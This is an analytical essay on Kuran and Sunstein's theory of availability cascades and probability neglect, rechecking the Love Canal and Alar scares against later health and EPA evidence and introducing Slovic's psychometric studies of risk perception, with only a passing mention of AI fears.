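# Values or errors? The risk scholars' case against Sunstein on public fear, and what it means for concern about AI

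## What is an availability cascade, and why did Sunstein distrust public fears?

Governments often face public alarm about a danger that most experts consider small. Since the late 1990s, risk scholars have disagreed about how to interpret this alarm. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, at first with the economist Timur Kuran, treated much of it as error. He argued that people misjudge how likely a harm is, pass the misjudgement on to one another, and push legislators into wasteful laws. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, Dan Kahan, a law professor, and others replied that such fears often express values, such as a dislike of dangers that people cannot control or that fall unfairly on a few.

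Two American scares are the standard examples. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood beside an old chemical waste dump in Niagara Falls, New York, fear of illness led to the relocation of hundreds of families between 1978 and 1980. The other scare was over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. A 1989 television report that it caused cancer made demand for apples plummet, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States. Anyone who doubts that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause mass unemployment or human extinction can make Sunstein's argument against the people who worry that it will.

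### From a mental shortcut to a cascade

Sunstein's account starts from bounded rationality, an idea economists owe largely to Herbert Simon. People have limited time, information and mental capacity, so they rely on shortcuts that produce predictable errors. The most important shortcut here is the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s. People who use it judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone with several acquaintances who have AIDS will tend to overestimate how common the disease is. More households buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, but the insured share falls as the memory fades. People overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution, which the news covers heavily, and underestimate deaths from strokes and asthma.

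The availability heuristic explains why one person misjudges a risk, but not why millions of people misjudge it in the same direction within a few months. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained this by pointing out that what comes easily to mind depends on what other people say in public. An availability cascade is the resulting self-reinforcing spread of a belief. The more often people hear the belief, the more plausible it seems, so they repeat it and others hear it more often.

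Two motives drive the process. In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it and may know more. In a reputational cascade, people voice a belief, or keep quiet about their doubts, to win approval or avoid blame. Kuran and Sunstein use a story about Love Canal to show how the two reinforce each other. A and B say that the canal is dangerous. C has doubts but agrees aloud to avoid looking stupid or callous. D then hears three alarmed neighbours and, not knowing that C is pretending, takes C's agreement as further evidence and becomes sincerely afraid.

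Officials can join a cascade before anyone pressures them. An official who privately thinks a chemical spill is harmless may hide that opinion in case the public later comes to see the spill as a disaster. Kuran and Sunstein call this "reputational insurance". If nobody voices a doubt for long enough, people who rely on public discussion for information stop having that doubt.

An availability entrepreneur is someone who draws public attention to a danger to start or feed a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include Lois Gibbs, who led the Love Canal homeowners, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group behind the campaign against Alar. The label does not imply bad faith, since many entrepreneurs, perhaps most, more or less believe what they say, partly because their friends believe it too. Companies also use the tactic, as when those that want limits on damages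 awards publicise the most extravagant jury verdicts. Kuran and Sunstein readily admit to using it themselves, having opened their article with three vivid scares.

### An informational cascade in numbers

Kuran and Sunstein describe the informational cascade in words, using the example of five people who, one after another, come to believe that a waste dump is dangerous. A short calculation shows how they can all reason sensibly and still be wrong.

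Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Each person has one piece of private evidence, which is right two times in three. People take turns saying whether they think the hazard is harmful. They hear the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who finds the odds even goes by her own evidence. If the first two people both say "harmful", both must have seen evidence of harm.

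The third person's evidence says "harmless". She should compare how probable this combination of evidence is in each case:

- If the hazard is harmful, the probability is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27.
- If the hazard is harmless, it is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27.

The combination is twice as probable if the hazard is harmful, so she should put the chance of harm at 2/3 and say "harmful", despite her own evidence. The fourth person can work out that the third would have said "harmful" whatever she had seen, so he learns nothing from her verdict and faces the same choice she did. Everyone after him is in the same position, so a hundred people may end up agreeing based on two pieces of evidence.

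If the hazard is harmless, the chance that the first two people are both misled is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. Some groups split at first and settle on a verdict later. Including those, one in five long queues ends in a false alarm. If the same hundred people had pooled their private evidence, about two thirds of it would have pointed to safety, and they would almost never have been wrong.

Kuran and Sunstein stress that such agreement is fragile because it rests on so little evidence. In the example, a single public test that found no harm, and was no more reliable than one person's evidence, would return the next doubter to even odds, and she would speak her own mind again. Reputational pressure can hide this fragility. A person who comes to doubt an established fear can expect to lose standing by saying so and has little hope of changing the public mood alone, so the fear may persist after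 the evidence that started it no longer holds up.

The arithmetic does not favour alarm. The first two people will both wrongly call a harmful hazard "harmless" as often as they will both wrongly call a harmless one "harmful", and the group may then ignore a real danger. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can hide risks as well as exaggerate them. They attribute the lean towards alarm to news outlets, which compete for audiences and so give danger more coverage than safety, and to politicians, who fear being seen as soft when children's health is at stake.

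### What the theory leaves open

Kuran and Sunstein concede that joining a cascade can be perfectly rational, since a person who knows little about a hazard usually gains by listening to people who may know more. They also see nothing irrational in caring about one's reputation. They add that relying on the availability heuristic may even be the best use of limited time, although people seem to rely on it more than they should.

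Cascades can also do good. When complaining about second-hand smoke looked prissy, no single person could change the custom by complaining, but campaigners changed it. A cascade requires people to influence one another. If an event that kills many people makes millions separately see a serious risk at once, each may be using the availability heuristic, but there is no cascade until some people's alarm begins to frighten others.

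Calling a fear a cascade describes how it spread, and true beliefs can spread the same way. The claim that Love Canal and Alar were costly mistakes must therefore rest on the science of those two cases. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that a reader who thinks the evidence justified the response in one case can reject that example and still accept their general argument. But if the theory doesn't depend on any particular example, showing that harmful cascades are common requires evidence beyond the examples.

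### Probability neglect

Sunstein soon added a second reason for distrust, this one about how individuals think. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when a danger stirs strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. By contrast, people using the availability heuristic do estimate how likely the harm is, by recalling examples.

His clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. The median answer for avoiding a $20 penalty was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent. For the same two chances of a painful but harmless electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10.

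Sunstein then ran his own experiment on 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked them for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, with seven options from $0 to "$800 or more". He randomly split them into four groups. For each group, the risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and the question either only mentioned cancer or described it as gruesome and intensely painful.

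| Description of the cancer | Mean payment, risk of 1 in 1,000,000 (median) | Mean payment, risk of 1 in 100,000 (median) | Rise in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71.25 ($25) | $194.44 ($100) | 173% |
| Vivid | $132.95 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) | 81% |

Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should pay roughly ten times as much, or more, to remove a risk ten times as large, but no group's payments rose nearly that much. The percentage increase was smaller with the vivid description, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The dollar increases were nearly the same, at about $123 and $108, so the gap in percentages comes mostly from the higher starting point in the vivid condition. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) later put the finding more strongly, saying that payments to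 remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic did not vary with a tenfold change in risk. That is true of the median payment in the 2002 figures, but not the mean.

The experiment thus gives good evidence that people respond too weakly to differences between small probabilities, but only weak evidence that emotion is the cause. It also shows how hard it is to separate preferences from errors, a problem throughout the dispute. The students offered more to avoid the gruesome cancer, but Sunstein concedes that some may have pictured an especially horrific death, and paying more to avoid a worse death is a preference. The only apparent mistake is that their offers changed so little with the probability.

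The same ambiguity affects studies by Peter Sandman and colleagues that Sunstein cites. At identical levels of risk, people felt far more threatened by radiation from nuclear waste than by radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The difference was about as large as the effect of multiplying the risk by 4,000. Sunstein interprets this as emotion making people neglect probability. A critic could answer that people felt more threatened by nuclear waste because, unlike radon, it is somebody's fault.

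Sunstein knew this reply, which its defenders call "rival rationality." It holds that experts count deaths, while ordinary people also care whether a risk is voluntary, controllable or fairly shared. He grants that this is partly true, and that government should take special care over risks concentrated among the poor. But he doubts that it explains most disagreements between experts and the public. He thinks ordinary people often fear shark attacks or nuclear power more than experts do because they know fewer of the facts or neglect probability.

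### Priorities and remedies

These errors matter to Sunstein because money spent on a small risk can't be spent on a large one. When Kuran and Sunstein wrote, tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year, and poor diet and lack of exercise another 300,000. Yet during the Love Canal scare, diet and exercise got almost no attention as national problems. Some safety rules, such as those for car steering columns and space heaters, cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while rules on certain carcinogens cost well over $10 million. Kuran and Sunstein also cite an estimate by a Harvard research group that the American government could save 60,000 more lives a year for the same money, or save as many lives as it already did for up to $31 billion less.

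Unlike the individual scares, these figures suggest that priorities were wrong across the board. They do not show that cascades were the reason, and Kuran and Sunstein claim only that cascades are part of the explanation. Other scholars, including the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling, had already questioned such cost-per-life figures.

Kuran and Sunstein propose reforms to make lawmaking less responsive to public alarm. A new congressional committee would rank risks and influence legislation and spending. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House unit that reviews regulations, would gain authority to set priorities and publicly correct false beliefs. Outside scientists would review the evidence for new rules, a public website would give the best estimate of each risk, and courts would strike down rules that plainly did more harm than good.

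Much of this relies on cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's expected gains and costs, usually in money, using expert estimates of risk. Kuran and Sunstein want it to inform policy and restrain hasty measures, but not to settle every decision. They reject government by technical experts alone. Even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power stations, bicycles need not come first, because citizens may have good reasons to find one risk less acceptable than the other. They think those reasons should count, as long as people have reflected on them and have the facts roughly right.

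Kuran and Sunstein recognise that scientists who review a popular fear may hold back their doubts for the same reasons as anyone else, so there is a case for letting them report anonymously. With such safeguards, Kuran and Sunstein argue, early and well-publicised peer review might have contained both scares, and a risk committee might have limited the size of Superfund, the costly federal programme for cleaning up waste sites. Congress created Superfund in 1980 after the publicity over Love Canal.

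## Were the alarms over Love Canal and Alar mistaken?

A public alarm can be mistaken because there was no hazard, because the hazard was smaller than people believed, or because the government did more than the hazard justified. An alarm can be mistaken in one of these ways but not another, since a real hazard may be tiny and still worth removing if that costs little. Kuran and Sunstein tend not to separate the three. Several of their facts also conflict with the primary records, and the most thorough study of Love Canal's residents was published after they wrote.

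### Love Canal as Kuran and Sunstein tell it

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the Niagara Falls school board for $1. The local government turned the area into a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses, with a school and playground where the canal had been.

After several wet years the canal overflowed in 1976. Local newspapers printed stories of black sludge, nauseating smells and children with burns. Officials ordered tests, which found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the findings in early 1978 but reported that the levels were not threatening. In June the newspaper stories alarmed Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby, and she began going door to door to organise protests.

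In August 1978 the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency and called the site a "great and imminent peril". He wanted to move only 25 people, all of them pregnant women or children under two. Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to everyone else if it could hurt those 25. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, soon agreed to move the 239 families nearest the canal at the state's expense, and President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency.

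Scientists who re-examined the evidence soon suggested that people were overstating the danger. But new studies in 1979 reported very high rates of miscarriage and disease. In 1980 the press obtained a study, later discredited, that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. A panel that Carey appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious harm, but its conclusions had little effect. In May 1980 residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more families. Congress passed the Superfund law later that year, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up waste sites.

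Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that the contamination at Love Canal, "assuming it occurred", ever posed a significant risk to anyone. They add that follow-up studies by the New York State Department of Health found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

### What happened to the residents' health

The contamination did occur. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) lists at least 200 chemicals in the dump and mentions odours, fires and minor explosions before 1976. Tests found numerous volatile chemicals in the basement air of the houses beside it. Some of the chemicals also reached residents' bodies. Researchers later analysed blood that the state had collected while residents still lived there. *Reproductive Outcomes among Former Love Canal Residents* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) reports that people who lived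 closest to the canal had higher levels of two industrial chemicals than people who lived further away.

Kuran and Sunstein cite a 1982 EPA survey that found "no evidence of environmental contamination". The survey took about 6,000 samples from the evacuated area and elsewhere, but it can't establish what families in the nearest houses were breathing four years earlier.

Evidence about illness was thin when Kuran and Sunstein wrote, and their source for the reassuring follow-up studies was a booklet on health scares by the American Council on Science and Health. But *Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes in the Love Canal Area* (Vianna, Polan and colleagues, 1980), a draft for the health department, presented evidence that miscarriage and low birth weight might be early signs of chemical harm. Two studies from the mid-1980s found no excess of underweight babies in the neighbourhood compared with outside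 groups. Within the neighbourhood, however, women whose homes stood on wet ground had more underweight babies than those on dry ground. The researchers had assumed that wet ground carried the chemicals, but nobody had established this.

In 1996 the department began a much larger study of the 6,181 people its staff had interviewed between 1978 and 1982. It traced 97 per cent of them and matched their names against state records of deaths, cancers and births up to 1996. It then compared them with people in the rest of Niagara County and in New York State outside New York City.

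Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, counted 725 deaths and could not show that the overall death rate differed from that of either comparison group. The cancer study covered 5,052 of the residents. The table gives the main comparisons with the state, with expected numbers calculated from the published ratios. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that the data do not rule out.

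| Cancer | Cases observed | Cases expected | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 304 | 320 | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| Lung and airways | 57 | 52 | 1.10 | 0.83–1.42 |
| Rectum | 17 | 13 | 1.28 | 0.74–2.04 |
| Bladder | 23 | 16 | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
| Kidney | 12 | 8 | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |

The first row is real evidence against a cancer disaster. It is hard to reconcile with an overall excess of more than about 5 per cent, or 16 cases. The bladder and kidney figures are higher, and other research has linked those cancers to similar chemicals, but chance could explain the higher figures. Residents exposed as children had about 17 times the rate of bladder and kidney cancer of other residents, but that figure is based on only two people. Cancer was not more common among people who had lived close to the canal for longer.

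Most of the study's weaknesses could have hidden harm. It included about 95 per cent of the people who lived there in the 1970s but only about 60 per cent of those from the 1960s, and probably fewer from the years when the dump was open. It left out cancers from before 1979 and cancers that people developed after leaving the state. Half the group was under 50 in 1996, which is young for cancer. The group was large enough to detect a moderate rise in cancer overall, but too small to say much about any one type. Nobody had measured the chemicals before 1978, so the researchers estimated exposure from where people had lived and when.

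Residents complained about some of these gaps. Scott (2008), in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration*, reported that Gibbs called the study a "final whitewash" and that another former resident said it had excluded many people. The department's estimates of who was missing partly support the complaint about exclusions. The Sun Journal (2004) reported that the department had also conceded it might be unable to link any unusual pattern of illness to the chemicals.

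The study has another limit, which more data would not remove. Because it followed people who had left, it measured the harm from their past exposure, not the harm that another 20 years in those houses would have done.

The births give the clearest sign of harm. Austin and colleagues identified 1,799 live births to 980 of the women between 1960 and 1996. Babies born at Love Canal before the relocation were more likely to be premature than babies statewide, a difference not easily explained by chance. Children conceived there were also less likely to be boys. Boys born between 1983 and 1996 had more birth defects than expected, but that could have been chance.

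The researchers tested many outcomes, so one or two striking results could be due to chance. Preterm birth also has many other causes. Still, the finding does not fit the claim that the state found no abnormal health trends. *Love Canal, Three Decades Later*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, concluded that residents were not especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects. That fairly summarizes the results on deaths and total cancers, but the results on births are less reassuring.

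There was a hazard at Love Canal, and people took in some of the chemicals. This probably caused some premature births. The harm was far smaller than residents feared in 1979, at least for cancer.

### Was it right to move the families?

The evacuations should be judged by what officials could have known at the time, and on that basis the first looks much better than the second. In August 1978 the state had found a mixture of chemicals in the air of houses beside the canal and had no quick way to learn what years of breathing them would do. Moving the 239 nearest families was a reasonable response, even though the later cancer results were mild.

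The roughly 700 families who left after May 1980 had lived further from the canal. Carter acted days after the chromosome study, which had no control group, reached the front pages. A later, better study compared residents with people in another part of the county and found no excess chromosome damage. In 1982 a federal review judged the emergency zone as habitable as its comparison areas. The second evacuation therefore comes closer to what Kuran and Sunstein describe, although its direct cost was modest. They put it at $3 million or more, plus $15 million in federal aid towards new homes.

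There may have been a cheaper way to deal with the site. According to the *Love Canal Factpack*, published by CHEJ, the campaign group that Gibbs went on to found, the city had received advice before the state began its own tests in March 1978. The consultants Calspan recommended covering the canal with clay, sealing the pumps in people's basements and laying drains to stop the waste from spreading. CHEJ says the city did nothing except put window fans in a few houses. CHEJ is hardly neutral, but the advice was sound enough that by 2004, the waste lay under a clay cap and a liner, with drains around it. That work was done only after a public outcry. If the city had acted sooner, fewer families might have had to leave.

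Superfund is harder to judge from this one case. Clapp (2009) notes in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* that similar evacuations elsewhere also helped bring about the hearings that led to the law. Kuran and Sunstein themselves say that the EPA was drafting a law on waste sites before the publicity began. Their complaint that the money would have saved more lives elsewhere could be true even if Love Canal was dangerous.

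### Alar as Kuran and Sunstein tell it

Growers used Alar, the trade name for daminozide, to keep apples on the tree longer and make them look better. Alar contains UDMH and also breaks down into it, and UDMH caused tumours in rodents at high doses. In February 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) released a report on pesticides in children's food. The television programme *60 Minutes* publicised the report, using a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones as a backdrop.

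The council had planned to repeat its message until the story spread without its help, and the plan worked. The actress Meryl Streep founded a protest group, shops and schools got rid of apples, and worried parents called doctors and poison-control centres in large numbers. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. They sued the broadcaster and lost because they had not proved its statements false, as LDRC's *MediaLawLetter October 1995* (1995) reported.

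Kuran and Sunstein present the science as a series of falling risk estimates. The council had put the risk to children at 1 in 4,200. The EPA put it at 1 in 111,000 and later lowered that to 1 in 250,000. A United Nations panel then found even the last figure too high and concluded that Alar does not cause cancer in mice. In a footnote, Kuran and Sunstein mention that David Rall, a former director of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and the paediatrician Philip Landrigan disagreed, writing in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that the Alar episode "was based on solid science".

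### Cancer "by age six"?

The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Intolerable Risk* (1989) dealt with the harm that might follow from exposure to pesticides during the first six years of life. When the study came out, the Los Angeles Times reported its prediction that 5,500 to 6,200 children might get cancer "sometime in their lives" because of what they ate before they were six (*Preschoolers Face 'Intolerable Risk' From Pesticides, Group Says*, 1989). Kuran and Sunstein wrongly say the council predicted that between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children, about one in every 4,200 exposed to Alar, would develop cancer by age six.

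That total also covered eight pesticides, including Alar. Kuran and Sunstein therefore dated the cancers decades too early and blamed all of them on Alar. The broadcast may have encouraged the second mistake. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, a defence of the council, criticises the programme for stressing Alar so much that people now think the whole report was about it.

The mistake about timing makes the council look foolish. Thousands of extra cancers in children under six would have been obvious to doctors within a few years, and their absence would have refuted the council. The council's actual prediction may still have been much too high, but nobody could have refuted it simply by looking, because extra cancers spread over the next 70 years could not be distinguished from the millions that occur anyway. Kuran and Sunstein took the figure from secondary works, including a book by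 the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, on whom they relied heavily for both scares.

### Did Alar cause cancer in animals?

The EPA was worried about Alar long before *60 Minutes* covered it. According to the agency's May 1989 notice in the Federal Register, the American government's official journal, it opened a special review in 1984 and drafted a ban on food uses in 1985. It then consulted a panel of outside scientists, who found the existing animal studies too weak to support a numerical estimate of risk. The Los Angeles Times article *It's About Apples, and Growers' Attempt to Make Them Redder* described one of the objections, from the manufacturer, Uniroyal, which argued that the mice in one early study had received too large a dose to show how the chemical behaves at lower ones.

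The EPA shelved the ban, cut the amount growers could spray, and ordered Uniroyal to run better studies. In one of these, mice drank water containing UDMH for a year. At the highest dose, 11 of 53 males and 8 of 51 females had tumours of the blood vessels. None of the 88 untreated mice had any. Rats showed no increase in tumours after a year, and neither did mice on much lower doses.

These results led the EPA to classify both chemicals as probable human carcinogens, and it kept that classification for UDMH after the studies were complete. In a later fact sheet, the EPA reported blood-vessel and lung tumours in mice and a slight increase in liver tumours in rats.

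The United Nations review, on the chemical-safety database IPCS INCHEM, also records more lung tumours in female mice given UDMH at 20 parts per million, a quarter of the highest dose. Kuran and Sunstein's statement that Alar does not cause cancer in mice leaves out UDMH, the breakdown product that had caused the concern. The statement can at best be true of Alar itself, and the EPA fact sheet disputes even that. Rall and Landrigan had the better case on whether there was a hazard.

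### How large was the risk?

Going from sick mice to children takes several assumptions. The EPA multiplied a potency factor, which it estimated from the mouse tumours, by the amount of UDMH in people's food. The factor was 0.88 for each milligram per kilogram of body weight per day, and the average American took in about 0.000047 milligrams per kilogram per day over a lifetime:

- Risk from UDMH in food: 0.88 × 0.000047 ≈ 4.1 in 100,000.
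- With the extra UDMH that forms in the gut: about 4.9 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000.

The agency presented such figures as upper bounds, so the true risk was probably lower. The figures were extrapolated from mice, and males on the top dose took in about 32,000 times as much for their weight as infants who were not breastfeeding. Those infants had the highest intake of any group, at 0.00041 milligrams per kilogram per day.

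That infant figure, nearly nine times the population average, also supports the council's main point that young children were getting far more of the chemical than adults. The EPA put the added lifetime risk of cancer at 5.2 in a million for one year at the infant level, and at 1.7 in a million for each year between the ages of one and six. Over the first six years of life, that adds up to 13.7 in a million, or about 1 in 73,000. This is the fairest figure to compare with the council's 1 in 4,200, since both concern cancer at any age from exposure in early childhood. The council's estimate is about 17 times higher.

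| Source of the estimate | Exposure | Added risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC, in the Los Angeles Times | Young children who consume a lot of apple juice and sauce | 1 in 1,100 |
| NRDC, in Kuran and Sunstein | Young children exposed to Alar | 1 in 4,200 |
| EPA, May 1989 | Whole population, over a lifetime | About 1 in 20,000 |
| EPA, May 1989, adding yearly figures | First six years of life | About 1 in 73,000 |
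| EPA, in Kuran and Sunstein | Not stated | 1 in 111,000 |
| EPA's later figure, in Kuran and Sunstein | Children exposed to Alar | 1 in 250,000 |
| California's agriculture department, in the Los Angeles Times | Not stated | Less than 1 in 5 million |

Part of this spread comes from measuring different things, and part from judgement. The EPA left the lung tumours out of its potency factor because this strain of mouse often gets them anyway. If it had used them instead, every EPA figure from May 1989 would have been about three times higher, and the gap with the council would have shrunk from 17-fold to about fivefold. British experts were less worried than either. Britain's agriculture minister told parliament that an independent committee had looked at all the data in April and found no health risk, though it wanted to see the remaining tests (Hansard, 1989).

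The council's estimate was probably far too high. But Kuran and Sunstein's series of shrinking numbers is too tidy, because it leaves out the EPA's estimate of a lifetime risk of 1 in 20,000, which the agency published three months after the broadcast.

### Should Alar have gone?

A parent who poured out apple juice gained almost nothing, because the risk from a few more months of exposure was tiny, as the EPA said. Even the council told the *Los Angeles Times* that it did not want to scare parents out of feeding their children fruit.

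A ban is a different matter, because it removes the exposure for good. Kuran and Sunstein say the withdrawal might not have survived "any form of cost-benefit analysis". But the EPA had weighed risks against benefits, as the pesticide law required, and decided that the risks of using Alar on food were greater. It expected a ban to raise the price of fresh apples by about 3 per cent and to cut the supply by 160 million pounds out of 8 billion. It also expected growers as a whole to gain slightly from the higher prices, though some growers of McIntosh and Stayman apples might go out of business. Many of Alar's benefits concerned how the fruit looked. It did not protect the crop from pests, though Kuran and Sunstein seem to assume that it did.

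The EPA estimated that banning Alar would cost society a net $18 million to $81 million at the 1988 level of use, probably near the lower end. At the higher 1985 level, the range would have been $44 million to $198 million. If the 1988 cost recurred every year, the cost per cancer prevented would depend on the risk. Among 245 million Americans, a lifetime risk of 4.9 in 100,000 means about 170 cancers a year, so preventing each one would cost roughly $100,000 to $500,000. At a lifetime risk of 1 in 250,000, the lowest figure that Kuran and Sunstein attribute to the EPA, there would be 14 cancers a year, and preventing each one would cost about $1.3 million to $5.8 million. The cost per life saved would be higher because some patients survive cancer, but much of the range would still be below the $10 million or more per life that Kuran and Sunstein object to in other rules on carcinogens.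 The ban would look like poor value only if the true risk was much lower still, which is possible.

One of their objections is that higher apple prices would lead people to eat less fruit, which could do more harm than Alar did. That is hard to believe of the ban, given a 2 per cent fall in the supply of fresh apples, though the scare itself may have put people off apples for a while. In six months, the scare also cost Washington State's growers alone more than the EPA expected a ban to cost society at the 1988 level of Alar use. Part of that loss was a gain for other sellers, because people who avoided apples bought other food.

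The EPA proposed the ban in May 1989, and Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for food use in June. In November, as EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989) announced, the agency accepted the company's request to cancel those uses permanently. The withdrawal was defensible, but the panic brought only a modest gain. The agency was already heading towards a ban, so the outcry mainly saved time and avoided a legal contest.

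### Does anything turn on the examples?

Kuran and Sunstein write that "nothing turns on the selected examples". This is true of the mechanism they describe, which doesn't depend on these two cases, and both show signs of it. Officials at Love Canal did soften their doubts, and apple juice did not need to be treated as toxic waste during the Alar scare.

It is less true of the claim that such alarms often end in bad law. Kuran and Sunstein say they picked these cases because the data illustrate so well how a cascade, rather than sound evidence, can drive regulation. If so, the cases should be among their best, but sound evidence supported both the first evacuation and the withdrawal of Alar. Their third example supports their argument better. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing 230 people, the government adopted security measures that cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year,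 although no evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. Kuran and Sunstein name other cases, such as asbestos in schools, but each would need the same checking.

The examples also show how hard it is to spot a harmful cascade from the way an alarm spreads. At Love Canal, the same campaigners used the same vivid stories to press first for an evacuation that the evidence supported and then for one that it barely supported. Someone watching the campaign could have told the two apart only with the air samples and a properly controlled study.

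Kuran and Sunstein's remedy was to get such evidence early, through peer review. The government had done this with Alar. Outside scientists examined the evidence in 1985, more than three years before the broadcast, and their doubts delayed the ban. The review led to better experiments, which then found tumours. Meanwhile, children kept eating the chemical, and by 1989 environmental groups were accusing the EPA of "foot-dragging".

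## Do people judge danger by more than the number of deaths?

The risk estimates for Love Canal and Alar count illnesses and deaths. If frightened people also cared about other things, such as who had put them in danger and whether they had any say in it, a gap between their fear and the estimates does not prove they were mistaken. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began measuring those other concerns in the 1970s.

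### Asking people to rate hazards

They started from a question the engineer Chauncey Starr had raised in 1969: how safe is safe enough? Starr assumed that society had already found a nearly ideal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so accident statistics would show which risks people accept. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, he concluded that the public would tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity such as skiing than from an involuntary hazard, such as food preservatives, with the same benefit. He also concluded that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that was twice as useful could be about eight times as dangerous.

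Slovic's group doubted that statistics reveal what people want, so they asked people directly. In the first study, 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, judged 30 activities and technologies. They thought the current risks of most of these were too high, so they were not satisfied with the balance society had reached. In this approach, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, people rate hazards on many qualities and researchers work out which qualities go with perceived risk.

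*Rating the Risks* (1979) compared four groups: League members and their spouses, college students, members of a business and professional club called the Active Club, and 15 experts in risk assessment. The first three groups had 95 people in total. Each person ranked the 30 hazards by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant 20 times as risky. Slovic reprinted the rankings in *Perception of risk* (1987), the article in *Science* that made this research widely known. The table shows some of these rankings, with 1 as the riskiest.

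| Hazard | League | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' scores followed annual deaths so closely that they seem to have taken "risk" to mean deaths per year, while the lay groups' scores followed deaths only moderately. Ignorance of the death toll cannot fully explain this difference, because League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards while estimating that it killed the fewest people in an ordinary year.

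Respondents were thinking of disasters, and almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous. More than a quarter expected 100,000. The government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. Part of the dispute was therefore about facts, which fits Sunstein's account better than Slovic's. But the official figure left out cancer deaths years later, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

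The experts ranked pesticides eighth for risk, one place higher than the League did and much higher than the Active Club did, which does not fit the picture of a fearful public and calm experts.

### From nine ratings to two factors

The same people rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. The scales asked:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon it kills
- how well the people exposed to it understand it
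- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

Many of these ratings rise and fall together. Hazards that people consider voluntary, for example, also tend to strike them as controllable and well known. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that would account for such overlaps. The researchers averaged each group's ratings and calculated how strongly each pair of qualities was correlated across the 30 hazards. They then found the weighted sum of the nine ratings that captured as much as possible of the difference between hazards, and another sum, unrelated to it, that captured as much as possible of what remained. Finally, they rotated the two so that each quality belonged mainly to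 one of them. If ratings are measured from their average, the result is roughly:

rating of hazard *i* on quality *j* ≈ *a*ⱼ × *D*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ × *U*ᵢ

Here *D* and *U* are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and *a* and *b* show how strongly the quality reflects each factor. The calculation produces these numbers, and the researchers then name the factors by looking at which qualities group together. They called the two factors dread risk and unknown risk. Hazards that score high on dread risk seem catastrophic, deadly, uncontrollable and, in later studies, unfair in who bears the danger and who gets the benefit. Hazards that score high on unknown risk are new, unseen, slow to do harm and poorly understood. Nerve gas is dreaded but familiar to science, microwave ovens in the 1970s were unfamiliar but not dreaded, and bicycles were neither. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of nearly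 every scale, while X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, scored far better.

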